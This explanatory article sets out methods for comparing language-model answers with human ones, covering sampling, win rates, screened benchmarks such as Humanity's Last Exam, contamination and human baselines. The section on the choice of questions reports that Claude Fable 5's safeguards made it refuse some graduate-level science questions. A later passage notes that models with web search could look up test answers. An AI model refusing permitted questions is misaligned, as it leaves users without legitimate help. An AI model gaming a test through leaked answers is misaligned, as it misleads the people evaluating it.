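# Do language models answer better than the average person? How to compare model and human answers

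## What it means to answer better than the average person

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of human writing to produce text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use language models to compose their answers. For several years researchers have compared these answers with human ones in creativity tests, office work, persuasion and law, and the models now often do better. In an Elon University survey, covered in The Decoder's *Nearly half of U.S. adults believe LLMs are smarter than they are*, 49% of the Americans who use language models considered the models more intelligent than themselves.

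The everyday claim that a language model answers better than the average person may well be true, but nobody can check it without first specifying which questions and which people it covers, how the answers are produced, and what counts as better.

The choice of questions matters because different questions are hard for models and for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on elementary questions of a kind that most people get right. People who tried such questions were least accurate on mathematics and rule-following (76%) and most accurate on pictures (84%), while the models were most accurate on mathematics (98%) and least accurate on pictures (83%). The two sets of figures come from different selections of questions, so only the order is comparable. Still, someone could make the models look better by asking for sums, or make people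 look better by asking how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. A result therefore needs a stated question population, meaning the full set of questions it is supposed to represent.

A claim that a model answers better than the average person must also specify who the people in the comparison group were and under what conditions they wrote their answers. Schneider, Fotrousi and Wohlrab (2025), in *A Reference Model for Empirically Comparing LLMs with Humans*, point out that there is no "one typical human" to compare with. Collins, in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, writes that people who debate whether AI should replace human judgement tend to picture an ideal human, such as a fine doctor with an excellent bedside manner, and forget how much real doctors vary.

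*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, specifies all four things, and its result sounds quite unlike the slogan. It compared models with professionals from 44 occupations on 220 work tasks from those occupations. The researchers drew three pieces of work from each model for each task. Three experts then compared each piece with the professional's, without being told who or what had made either. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, did as well as the professional or better in 47.6% of cases, a score that is now long out of date.

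### Why the same question gets different answers

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model takes in the question and whatever it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampler picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until the sampler picks a special token that ends the answer.

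Suppose that after the words "The capital of Australia is" the token "Canberra" has probability 0.95 and "Sydney" has 0.05. One answer in twenty will name the wrong city, and every later token will build on the mistake. The probability of a whole answer $a$ to a question $q$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i} P(t_i \mid q, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

A model has a probability distribution over answers to a question, rather than a single answer. The spread of that distribution depends partly on a setting called temperature, and each reply is one draw from it. Corvelo Benz and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two models that are identical copies, though the tester doesn't know this. On some questions one copy will be right and the other wrong, so a tester who draws one answer per question may well rank one above the other.

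Kelly and colleagues put each question to each model six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. On average, the same five models would be right on all of sixteen tries, four at each of four closely related versions of a question, 85.8% of the time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got right on only some tries. Single human answers were right 90.8% of the time, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the models' single-try scores because it covers only one version of each question, and only questions that at least three in four people had solved.

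Models also differ in how consistently they succeed at the same task. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in data analysis, repeating the tasks barely changed GPT-6 Astra's success, while two other models passed many tasks on some tries and failed them on others.

People's answers vary too, but a researcher cannot repeatedly sample one person as they can a model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) notes that humans cannot completely forget their previous thoughts, so a person's second answer to a question is never independent of the first. In practice, the human equivalent of asking one model a hundred times is asking a hundred people once each.

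### Average answer quality

With these pieces in place, "better on average" can have an exact meaning. Let $p(q)$ be the weight of question $q$ in the question population, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let $s(q,a)$ be the quality score of answer $a$ to question $q$. The average answer quality of a model $M$ is

$$A_M = \sum_q p(q) \sum_a P_M(a \mid q)\, s(q,a)$$

and that of the human comparison group $H$ is

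$$A_H = \sum_q p(q) \sum_a P_H(a \mid q)\, s(q,a)$$

The inner sum averages over the possible answers to one question, and the outer sum averages over questions. In the first formula, $P_M(a \mid q)$ is the probability that the model writes answer $a$. In the second, $P_H(a \mid q)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the group, working under the stated conditions, gives answer $a$. Both formulas must use the same weights $p(q)$ and scoring rule $s$. Otherwise, $A_M - A_H$ reflects differences in the test as well as in the quality of the answers.

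Researchers can't compute these sums in full, so they estimate them. They take $N$ questions, collect several answers to each, average the scores within each question, and then average across questions. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, combines its scores this way. Averaging within questions first gives each question equal weight. Suppose one question has ten answers with a mean score of 8 and another has two answers with a mean of 2. This method gives 5, while averaging all twelve scores together gives 7 because the easier question has more answers.

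We have to infer how a model would do on the whole question population from its score on $N$ questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tested questions as a random draw from a much larger unseen set, and splits the score on each question into a mean for that question and a random part that changes from try to try. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" on the questions in the test from "generalized accuracy" on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy is weak. Similar averages can also come with different patterns of variation. The models that NIST examined scored about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. They tended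 to get a given table problem consistently right or consistently wrong, but their answers to the same argument question varied more.

### Five claims that sound alike

"Better than the average person" can mean at least five things. Here, $A_h$ is the average quality of person $h$'s answers over the question population.

- The model has a higher mean: $A_M > A_H$.
- The model has a higher win rate: when its answer meets the answer of a randomly chosen person to the same question, raters prefer the model's more than half the time, with a tie counting as half a win for each side.
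- The model beats the median person: $A_M$ is above the middle value when the whole group stands in order of $A_h$.
- The model beats most people: $A_M > A_h$ for some stated share of the group, say 85%.
- The model beats the best person: $A_M$ is above the highest $A_h$ in the group.

Some of these meanings can give different results even in a group of five. Suppose the five people's average scores are 2, 6, 7, 7 and 8. Their median is 7, but the one very low score brings their mean down to 6. A model that averages 6.5 scores above the group's mean but below the median person, and it beats only two of the five people.

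The difference between the mean and the win rate causes the most confusion. Suppose a model scores 7 on nine answers in ten and 0 on the tenth, while a person always scores 6.5. The model wins 90% of the comparisons, but its mean is only $0.9 \times 7 + 0.1 \times 0 = 6.3$, which is lower than the person's. The win rate measures how often one answer scores higher than the other, but not by how much. If the model's bad answer scored 6 instead of 0, its win rate would still be 90%, but its mean would rise to 6.9, above the person's. A model can also have the higher mean and lose most of the comparisons. If it scores 6 on nine answers in ten and 10 on the tenth, its mean is 6.4, but it loses 90% of the comparisons with a person who always scores 6.2. *Adjusted Win Ratio with Stratification* (2019), a statistics paper, makes the general point that a win probability above one half does not reflect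 the difference in means.

Which of the two measures is more useful depends on how much harm a bad answer can do. Someone who wants a birthday message can see that one is bad and ask again, so the win rate is probably the better guide. For someone who wants to know a safe dose of a medicine, the tenth answer matters most.

A win rate is an average over questions, so it depends on how they are weighted. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives an example with two questions, where the win probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. The win rate is 0.75 if the questions have equal weight, but 0.675 if the second has three times the weight of the first. A win rate is also different from the share of people the model beats. Toohey (2026), in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, reports a win rate of 75%. A model could get that result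 by beating every professor in the study on three-quarters of the questions, in which case it may well be better overall than all of them. It could also get it by beating three-quarters of the professors on every question, in which case the other quarter are better than the model.

One can work back from the win rate to the mean only with an extra assumption. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) notes that the two are equivalent if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns head-to-head results into strength scores, but real preferences need not follow it. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether a meaningful numerical quality exists when pairwise comparisons are the only evidence, since they may yield only an order. The mean also has a weakness, because it treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from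 6 to 7, which a rater may not have intended.

Research on creativity shows how much the last three claims can differ. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) cites results from 2023 in which GPT-4 outscored about 85% of people on one test of verbal creativity, while 9.4% of people outscored the most creative AI system on another test. AI beat most people on both tests, but it did not beat the best people on the second. The University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* also places ChatGPT-4 above the average person and well below highly creative people. With newer models, *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) found no significant difference between leading models and people in general on a word-association test, though the best person scored 0.8501 and the best model 0.8251. The best human score depends on how many people take the test, because the best of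 ten thousand will usually beat the best of ten.

Those models are old now, and in some fields researchers have begun comparing AI with experts. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters, and found that the AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts. This is a much stronger result than beating the average person, but it describes experts as a group, so an individual expert could still be more persuasive than the AI.

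### Answer quality, usefulness and longer work

All five claims are about how a rater sees the answer, but the person who asked may instead care whether it leaves them better off than no answer would. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this with 3,132 participants, using difficult questions chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. With AI available they almost never declined, they were right about a third as often as participants without it, and their confidence nearly doubled. The experiments show that a score of 0 can be too high for a bad answer, because some of those people would otherwise have said that they did not know. Because of how the questions were chosen, the experiments cannot show how often advice misleads people in ordinary use.

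Usefulness can also differ from quality when the answers are good, because the partner who writes the better single reply is not necessarily the better partner. McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, describes a Penn State study in which 68 pairs of people, and 72 people who each worked with AI, did brainstorming and creative writing. The people with AI produced more, but the human pairs tended to be more creative, and their advantage grew as the work went on.

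The tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues used take a professional seven hours on average, but each came with its full context in one prompt. In a real job, it often takes effort to find out what the task is, and the models did worse when the researchers supplied less context. In *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a test on professional workbooks, the best of 20 model configurations passed 38.3% of its attempts and the median configuration passed 19.3%. These rates are measured against a fixed standard, so they don't show how people would have done, but they suggest that success with short questions is a poor guide to success with a large spreadsheet. OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, distinguishes performance on a task from the ability behind it, since a model can succeed by a shortcut or fail because of a demand that has little to do with that ability.

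### The steps of a comparison

Schneider and colleagues drew on 26 papers to identify the decisions such a study involves. They advise researchers to settle the purpose first, then work backwards from the conclusion they hope to be able to draw to the material they will need.

1. Write down the purpose, which of the five claims is at stake, and what result would count against it.
2. Define the question population and draw the questions from it.
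3. Define the human comparison group, including the time, tools and incentives that its members get.
4. Fix the model's settings and the number of answers per question, then collect the answers from both sides.
5. Choose the raters and the scoring rule, and hide from the raters who or what wrote each answer.
6. Average within questions and then across them, or compute the win rate with a stated rule for ties, and work out the uncertainty.
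7. Report the result for those questions, those people and that measure, and set it against the expectation from step 1.

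## Choosing the questions

The description of a question population should let another researcher decide whether a given question belongs to it and how much that question counts. "Medical questions" is too vague. "First messages about health that adults in Canada sent to a chatbot in October 2026" is much better, though it leaves open whether a question that ten thousand people asked should count ten thousand times or once. If it counts every time someone asks it, $p(q)$ is the chance that the next message will be $q$, which suits a claim about everyday usefulness. For a claim about how wide a range of questions a model can handle, it makes more sense to count each distinct question once, so that rare questions have as much weight as common ones.

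The simplest way to draw from the population is at random from a complete list, such as a log of messages. A random draw may contain very little of what matters most, however. If 2% of the messages describe a medical emergency, a sample of 200 will have about four of them. The researcher can instead divide the population into kinds, draw a fixed number of questions from each kind, and restore the true shares when averaging:

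$$A = \sum_k W_k \, \bar{s}_k$$

Here $W_k$ is the share of kind $k$ in the population and $\bar{s}_k$ is the average score on the questions of that kind.

After drawing a sample, researchers often remove questions that are vague or have no agreed answer. This makes scoring easier, but the result then describes only the remaining questions, so researchers should report how many they removed and why.

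### How the mix can reverse a result

Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard questions right, while people get 70% and 60%. If 80% of the questions are easy, the model scores $0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 40 = 80\%$ and people score $0.8 \times 70 + 0.2 \times 60 = 68\%$. If 80% are hard instead, with nothing else changed, the model scores 50% and people score 62%.

If $e$ is the share of easy questions, the model's lead is

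$$0.2e - 0.2(1 - e) = 0.4e - 0.2$$

which is zero when $e = 0.5$. At that point both sides score 65%. A researcher who draws equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and forgets to restore the true shares, will report a tie whichever population the questions came from.

This reversal can happen only because the model does better than people on one kind of question and worse on the other. If it did better on both, it would score higher on any mix of questions, as long as people answered the same mix. If the mixes differed, it could still score lower. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy and 50% of hard questions right, and people get 80% and 40%. If 80% of the model's questions are hard and 80% of the people's are easy, the model scores 58% and the people 72%. Something like this can happen whenever people choose which questions to answer, as they do on quiz sites and advice forums.

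A model can also skip questions. Claude Fable 5 had safeguards that made it refuse some requests, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports how this affected its scores in tests by the firm Vals AI. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second with a setting that passed refused questions to another model. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. The first score measures the service a user gets with that setting on, and the second measures the model alone. Its overall score across the firm's tests fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a broad average can hide a large drop on one kind of question.

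### Where the questions come from

Claims about everyday usefulness are best based on questions that people really ask. In *Do great minds think alike?*, Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024) distinguish these information-seeking questions from probing questions, which test the answerer. Information-seeking questions are hard to score because they may leave out context or rest on a false assumption. Human answers to them are also scarce because, as Gor and colleagues point out, people answer trivia as a hobby but not search queries. A researcher who wants a human comparison group will usually have to recruit one. Chatbot logs may also be biased, since people probably ask a chatbot the questions they expect it to answer well.

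Exams come with a marking scheme, and often with the results of thousands of people who took them under known conditions. They can support a claim that a model would pass, or would outscore a given share of candidates. They are weaker evidence that the model could do the job the exam qualifies people for. Examiners can leave out many skills because people who know the material usually have those skills too, but a model may not. Many exams also have years of past papers and study guides online. Gor and colleagues are "highly dubious" of claims that AI has surpassed people on multiple-choice tests of this kind.

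Experts can write questions that no examination covers and that no model has seen. Such questions can support a claim about the work the experts had in mind, as with the occupational tasks in GDPval. But the mix of subjects depends on who volunteers and what the organisers reward. In Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written test, 41% of the questions are mathematical and 9% come from the humanities and social sciences. That emphasis is reasonable for a test of deep reasoning, but mathematics makes up a much smaller share of the questions people ask in daily life.

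The last source is questions that researchers keep because models failed them. These help researchers find weaknesses and tell strong models apart. They can't fairly support the claim that people answer better than models, because only the models' answers determined which questions were kept. Researchers can also select questions because people solved them. The human scores from Kelly and colleagues cover only questions that at least three in four people had solved, so those scores were bound to be high.

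### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 2,500 difficult academic questions, called HLE. By then, leading models were scoring over 90% on MMLU, an older and widely used test, which left little room to measure further progress. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that nearly 1,000 experts wrote the questions, with a prize pool of $500,000.

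Before submitting a question, each contributor had to try it on several leading models. If the question needed an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. If it was multiple-choice, one model could get it right, since that might be a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test. Expert reviewers and the organisers then cut these to the final set.

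A low first score results partly from keeping only the questions that the model got wrong. Suppose a model always solves 40 of 100 candidate questions, never solves another 40, and solves the remaining 20 half the time, for an average of 50%. A contributor tries each question on the model once and keeps those it gets wrong, which will be the 40 it never solves and about 10 of the unreliable ones. When the same model takes this new 50-question test, it will get about 5 right, or 10%, even though its ability hasn't changed.

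"Humanity's Last Exam" calls the low scores "partially by design" and attributes the few correct answers largely to model randomness. It also warns that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

The questions were also hard for DeepSeek R1, which wasn't used in the screening. It scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, close to the 8.0% that o1, one of the screening models, scored on the full set. If the screening had only selected questions that those particular models happened to get wrong, R1 should have done much better. R1's score doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from the screening, though, because models trained on similar text may well fail on similar questions.

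The published scores have no human comparison group. The consortium contrasts the models with the "expert human frontier", a level no single person reaches. One question asks how many tendons a certain hummingbird bone supports, and another asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription on a Roman tombstone. Few people could answer both, and an average person would probably score close to zero on the questions that need an exact answer. Even the models of early 2025, with their single-digit scores, may therefore have beaten the average person on this test.

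Scores have since risen a great deal. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, now uses HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the same two organisations. The scores for Claude Mythos Preview come from a page also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, which summarises tests by Anthropic, Claude's developer.

| Model | When | Test | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | early 2025 | HLE | no | 2.7% |
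| o1 | early 2025 | HLE | no | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | early 2025 | HLE, text only | no | 8.5% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | HLE | no | 25.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | HLE | no | 56.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | HLE | yes | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | HLE-Diamond | no | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | HLE-Diamond | no | 64% |

The rows don't form a single series, because the questions and tools differ. For example, web search and other tools added about eight points to Mythos Preview's score. But the model scored 56.8% on the original test without tools, so most of the rise since early 2025 didn't come from them. The screening selected questions that the models of late 2024 could not answer, but it couldn't be used to predict how long models would keep failing them.

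Screening can also make later gains look larger. Suppose the imaginary model improves and always solves 10 of the 40 questions it used to get wrong. Its average rises from 50% to 60% on the original 100 questions, but from 10% to 30% on the 50 screened questions. A screened test also can't show whether a new model has become worse at the questions the old one could answer, because most of them have been removed.

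Test makers still remove questions that models can answer. Artificial Analysis scores models on 40 of the 70 research-level physics questions in CritPt v2. It left out the 30 that seven leading models solved on all five of their attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40. If it also solved the other 30, it would score 84% on the full set. The smaller set suits the firm's purpose of ranking leading models, but it would be a poor choice for comparing models with physicists.

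### Biases that favour the model

Many question sets unintentionally favour models. Automatic marking works best when a question has one short answer and the text contains everything needed to find it. The HLE consortium prohibited open-ended questions and asked for precise, unambiguous ones. Gor and colleagues likewise wanted questions that would not force them to "question the question". But colleagues, patients and customers often leave out the most important fact, and answering them well depends largely on noticing this and asking about it. A test of complete questions does not measure that skill. This could have a large effect on a comparison, since a person who knows the asker may already know the missing fact.

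The test questions may also have appeared in the model's training data. Training makes a model more likely to produce the text it was trained on, so if that text includes a test question with its answer, the model may reproduce the answer without being able to solve a similar question. Researchers call this training-data contamination. Suppose 30 of 100 questions appeared in the training data, and the model gets 95% of those right but only 60% of the rest. It scores 70.5% overall, but 60% is a better estimate of how it would do on new questions.

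How much it matters that a model has already seen test questions and their answers depends on which questions the claim covers. If the claim is about the questions people ask most often, a model that has seen good answers to them will have the same advantage in use. If the claim is about new problems, the advantage will disappear outside the test. People can also benefit from earlier exposure, since exam candidates study past papers and quiz players practise on old questions.

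The usual protection is to keep some questions or answers private. The HLE organisers hold back a private set, and they separately list models released after the test because their builders had access to the public questions. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its main index on tests with private questions or held-out answers, although its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page does not list HLE-Diamond among the private ones. However, outsiders can't inspect private questions for the other biases described here.

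A model with web search can also find the answers online. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on HLE with tools, it blocked websites known to discuss the test. Another model then read the transcripts and flagged answers that seemed to come from such sources. Confirmed cases counted as wrong.

### Measuring difficulty and skill together

So far "easy" and "hard" have been labels that someone attached to the questions. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates difficulty from the answers themselves. It starts with a record of who got which question right, then finds the skill of each answerer and the difficulty of each question that best fit the record. In its simplest form, the probability that answerer $i$ gets question $j$ right is

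$$P_{ij} = \sigma(s_i - d_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $s_i$ is the answerer's skill and $d_j$ is the question's difficulty. If skill equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. If skill is one unit higher, it is about 73%, and if skill is one unit lower, about 27%.

This simple version can't reproduce the reversal described earlier. With one skill per answerer, whoever has more of it is more likely to be right on every question, so a model could never lead on the easy questions and trail on the hard ones. Gor and colleagues therefore built CAIMIRA, a version with several skills:

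$$P_{ij} = \sigma\Big(\sum_k r_{jk}\,(s_{ik} - d_{jk})\Big)$$

The new term $r_{jk}$ is the relevance of skill $k$ to question $j$, and the relevances for each question add up to 1. Suppose the easy questions in the reversal depend only on the first skill, the hard ones depend only on the second, and all the difficulties are zero. A model with skills of 2.2 and −0.4 would then get 90% and 40% right, and people with skills of 0.85 and 0.4 would get 70% and 60%. CAIMIRA estimates relevance and difficulty from a question's text, its correct answer and a Wikipedia summary, so it can do this even for questions that nobody has answered yet.

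The data came from Quizbowl, a trivia game in which each question is a series of clues that become easier. For each question, Gor and colleagues made one item with one clue, another with two, and so on, for a total of 3,042 items. They analysed over 300,000 responses from 155 people and about 70 AI systems. Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, so the researchers grouped them into 20 "agents" of one, five, ten or fifteen players, and usually settled disagreements by majority vote. All the players had Quizbowl experience, and some agents were effectively teams, so the results are weak evidence of how well the average person answers.

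Five skills were enough to describe the responses. People did best on questions that required them to identify something from an indirect description, such as the plot of a story without any names. Large models such as GPT-4 Turbo often did better than people on questions about historical events, for example who died from a crossbow bolt while besieging a particular castle. Both did well on scientific facts. GPT-4 Turbo also matched individual players on some of the harder indirect questions, but Gor and colleagues warned against calling this superhuman, because the questions had been public since 2011 and the model's training data was unknown.

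These findings date from 2024, when models were strong at recalling facts and weak at reasoning from indirect clues. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis found the opposite pattern on HLE-Diamond, which is half reasoning questions and half knowledge questions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but only 58% and 50% on the knowledge questions. The result can't show whether people have lost their lead on indirect clues, because the questions are very different from Quizbowl's and no people took the test. But it does make CAIMIRA's list of strengths and weaknesses a bad guide to current models.

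Item response theory remains useful for choosing questions, but a test designer will want to drop any question that everyone gets right, because it doesn't help show who is more skilled. An estimate of average answer quality should still include such questions if people really ask them. Dropping them exaggerates the gap between the model and people. For example, if a model gets 90% and people get 80% on a test where everyone, including the model, gets the same half of the questions right, dropping that half changes the scores to 80% and 60%.

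### Checking for a skewed set

The easiest check is to report the scores for each kind of question and calculate the mix at which the model and people would have the same average score. In the reversal above, they tie when half the questions are easy. If the true mix could plausibly fall on either side of the tie point, the study has not established which is better on average.

Researchers can find out what a screening procedure removed by giving a random sample of the rejected questions to both the models and the people. If a model fails most of the accepted questions but solves nearly all the rejected ones, the screening removed the questions that model answers well. Testing models that weren't used in the screening also helps, as it did with DeepSeek R1.

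Contamination should make models score higher on old or public questions than on new or private ones of the same difficulty. If the difficulty differs, that alone could explain the gap. When Artificial Analysis released a public sample of its AA-Omniscience knowledge test, it adjusted the sample so that models performed alike on the public and private questions. If models later do better on the public ones, contamination is a likely explanation. Small changes to a question can also reveal a memorised or superficial answer. Artificial Analysis's AA-Symmetry test checks whether a model's decision stays the same when the options are moved or reworded, and whether it stays consistent when the question is negated.

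Someone should also check the answer key. In a final audit of 200 HLE questions, the consortium estimated that experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of the public set. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a disagreement rate of about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Disagreement doesn't prove that the key is wrong, but errors in a key lower the scores of the best answerers most. If one answer in ten is wrong, someone who always gives the correct answer scores 90%, while the expected score of someone who knows nothing stays the same.

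## Choosing the people to compare with

The average quality of human answers depends on who is in the comparison group and the conditions they work in. A doctor answering a stranger's question on a phone between appointments will write quite a different answer than they would with an hour, a fee and a medical library.

Researchers mostly choose among four groups: the general public, the people who would normally answer the question, trained professionals, and the best professionals. Most adults don't know a given tax rule, so explaining it better than the average adult is a low bar. Someone with a tax question will care more about whether the model answers better than the relative or accountant they would otherwise ask.

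Many published comparisons leave out information readers need to interpret the human score, which researchers call a human baseline. Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025 and concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims that models outperform people. They turned their framework into a checklist that covers design, recruitment, testing, analysis and reporting. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports that 49 of 101 tests of models that answer questions about pictures had a human baseline, and only one of those 49 stated a time limit.

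*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, has its own checklist. It covers the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a human baseline must explain why. Such a checklist should also include participants' pay, because it affects how hard they try.

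### The general public

To make a claim about the average person, researchers need something close to a random sample of adults, which is slow and expensive to get. Most instead use volunteers or people paid to do short online tasks through platforms such as Prolific and Mechanical Turk. Neither group is typical of the public, because people on the platforms have a lot of practice with online tests and volunteers tend to like the subject.

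The largest creativity comparison, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), used results from 100,000 volunteers in five English-speaking countries, about 80% of them in the United States. The sample was split equally between men and women and across five age groups. The volunteers had heard of the creativity test from news articles, social media or friends, and took it on its official website. Balancing a sample by age and sex doesn't make it representative in other ways, and people who seek out a creativity test are probably better at it than people who don't.

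The test was the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program measures how far apart the words are in meaning. The University of Toronto gives the example of "cat" and "thimble", which are further apart than "cat" and "dog". Scores typically fall between 50 and 100. The models dated from January 2023 to June 2025, and each took the test 500 times. Several scored above the human average. GPT-4, at its highest temperature setting, averaged 85.6, better than 72% of the people. But no model reached the average of the top half of people.

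The average of the top half of people is well above the median person's score because it includes the very best scorers, so the result doesn't show that half of all people were more creative than any of the models. The table shows roughly where these averages lie if scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The last column uses the mean of 80.86 and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 6.58 that Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* for a different sample of 26,585 people.

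| Group | Share of all people who score below the group's average | Illustrative average score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50% | 80.9 |
| Top half | 79% | 86.1 |
| Top quarter | 90% | 89.2 |
| Top tenth | 96% | 92.4 |

A model could therefore beat three people in four and still score below the average of the top half, as GPT-4 nearly did.

The comparison with the top groups also favours people because Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues picked the top tenth by their scores on the test itself. The group therefore includes some people who were lucky that day, and its average would probably fall if they took the test again. If the correlation between people's scores on two attempts were 0.7, the top tenth in the table would average about 89 on a second attempt, rather than 92. The models didn't have this advantage because each model's score was an average over all its valid attempts. A fairer method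 is to pick the top tenth on one attempt and compare the model with their scores on another.

Even the average person's score varies between samples. In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, an earlier study of GPT-4, the human participants averaged 76.95 on the same task. A model that scored 79 would have beaten that average but not the average in Zhuo's sample. Small differences in scoring may explain some of the four-point gap, but a model's lead over "the average person" can be smaller than the difference between two groups of people. *A preliminary, large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* also used the task and found that models were no more creative on average than diverse human samples. According to HKU Bulletin (2026), a magazine of the University of Hong Kong, the 10,000 people in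 that study came from Asia, North America, Europe and Australia.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also compared haikus and film synopses, and here the human texts scored higher than GPT-4's on a measure of how widely their ideas ranged. But these texts came from a haiku website and a film database, and the researchers suggest that the writers were probably more skilled than the general public. Since both the task and the people changed, we can't tell from this result whether models are worse at writing than at listing words or were just compared with more skilled people. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) questions whether the word task is a valid measure for language models, since it mainly captures novelty, which is only one part of creativity.

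### The people who would normally answer

For many questions, the natural comparison is with the people who answer them now. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), a famous early study, made this comparison for medical questions. The researchers randomly chose 195 questions that a physician had answered in October 2022 on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where moderators check the credentials of the volunteers who answer. That December, the researchers entered the same questions into ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and saved its replies.

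Three health professionals from a team of five, all of whom had co-written the paper, judged each pair of replies. They had to choose the better reply without knowing which was ChatGPT's. They preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 78.5% of ChatGPT's replies as good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians' replies. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

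An obvious objection is that the physicians put less effort into their replies, which averaged 52 words to ChatGPT's 211. Collins downloaded the replies and found many of the physicians' curt. One physician told someone from a family of vaccine sceptics to see a general practitioner, who would "sort you out bro". Another only asked a person worried about pancreatic cancer why they thought they had it. That question could be a sensible start to a consultation, but it is a poor final answer, and in 94% of the exchanges the physician replied only once.

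The raters can also prefer an answer for reasons other than its medical content. One runner asked about having hit their head on a metal bar, and the physician listed the symptoms that would mean they should see a doctor. The raters gave this reply 4.67 out of 5 for quality and ChatGPT's much longer reply 4.33. All three raters still preferred ChatGPT's reply, which they rated far higher for empathy. An answer's length can also bias raters.

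The study used real questions from the forum and the replies people got there, so it supports the claim that ChatGPT would have served those people better, as the raters judged it. It does not show that GPT-3.5 gave better medical advice than physicians could give. To test that, researchers would need to pay physicians to write the best replies they could, and give the physicians and the model the same instructions about length and tone.

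Later studies of forum replies have mostly changed the raters or the model, but still used replies that physicians wrote in a hurry. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison with a large sample of online participants, who also rated the chatbot's replies higher. The researchers then coded the wording and found that the chatbot's replies appeared less hurried. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* used newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its assessors gave physicians' Reddit replies at least 45% negative ratings in nine of ten areas, and gave Gemini's replies over 90% positive ratings in nine of the ten. Testing a better model shows more about what AI can do, but not how well the physicians would have done if they had tried harder.

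In another setting, *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians with ChatGPT on real requests for advice about medicines. The physicians did better, although their median reply was 77 words and ChatGPT's was 186. So shorter answers don't always do worse, but the raters recognised ChatGPT's replies almost every time, which may have affected their judgement.

### Trained professionals and their tools

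Recruiting professionals for a study lets the researcher control their effort and conditions, but those conditions may be unlike their ordinary work. In the Microsoft study *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file supplies findings only when asked for them.

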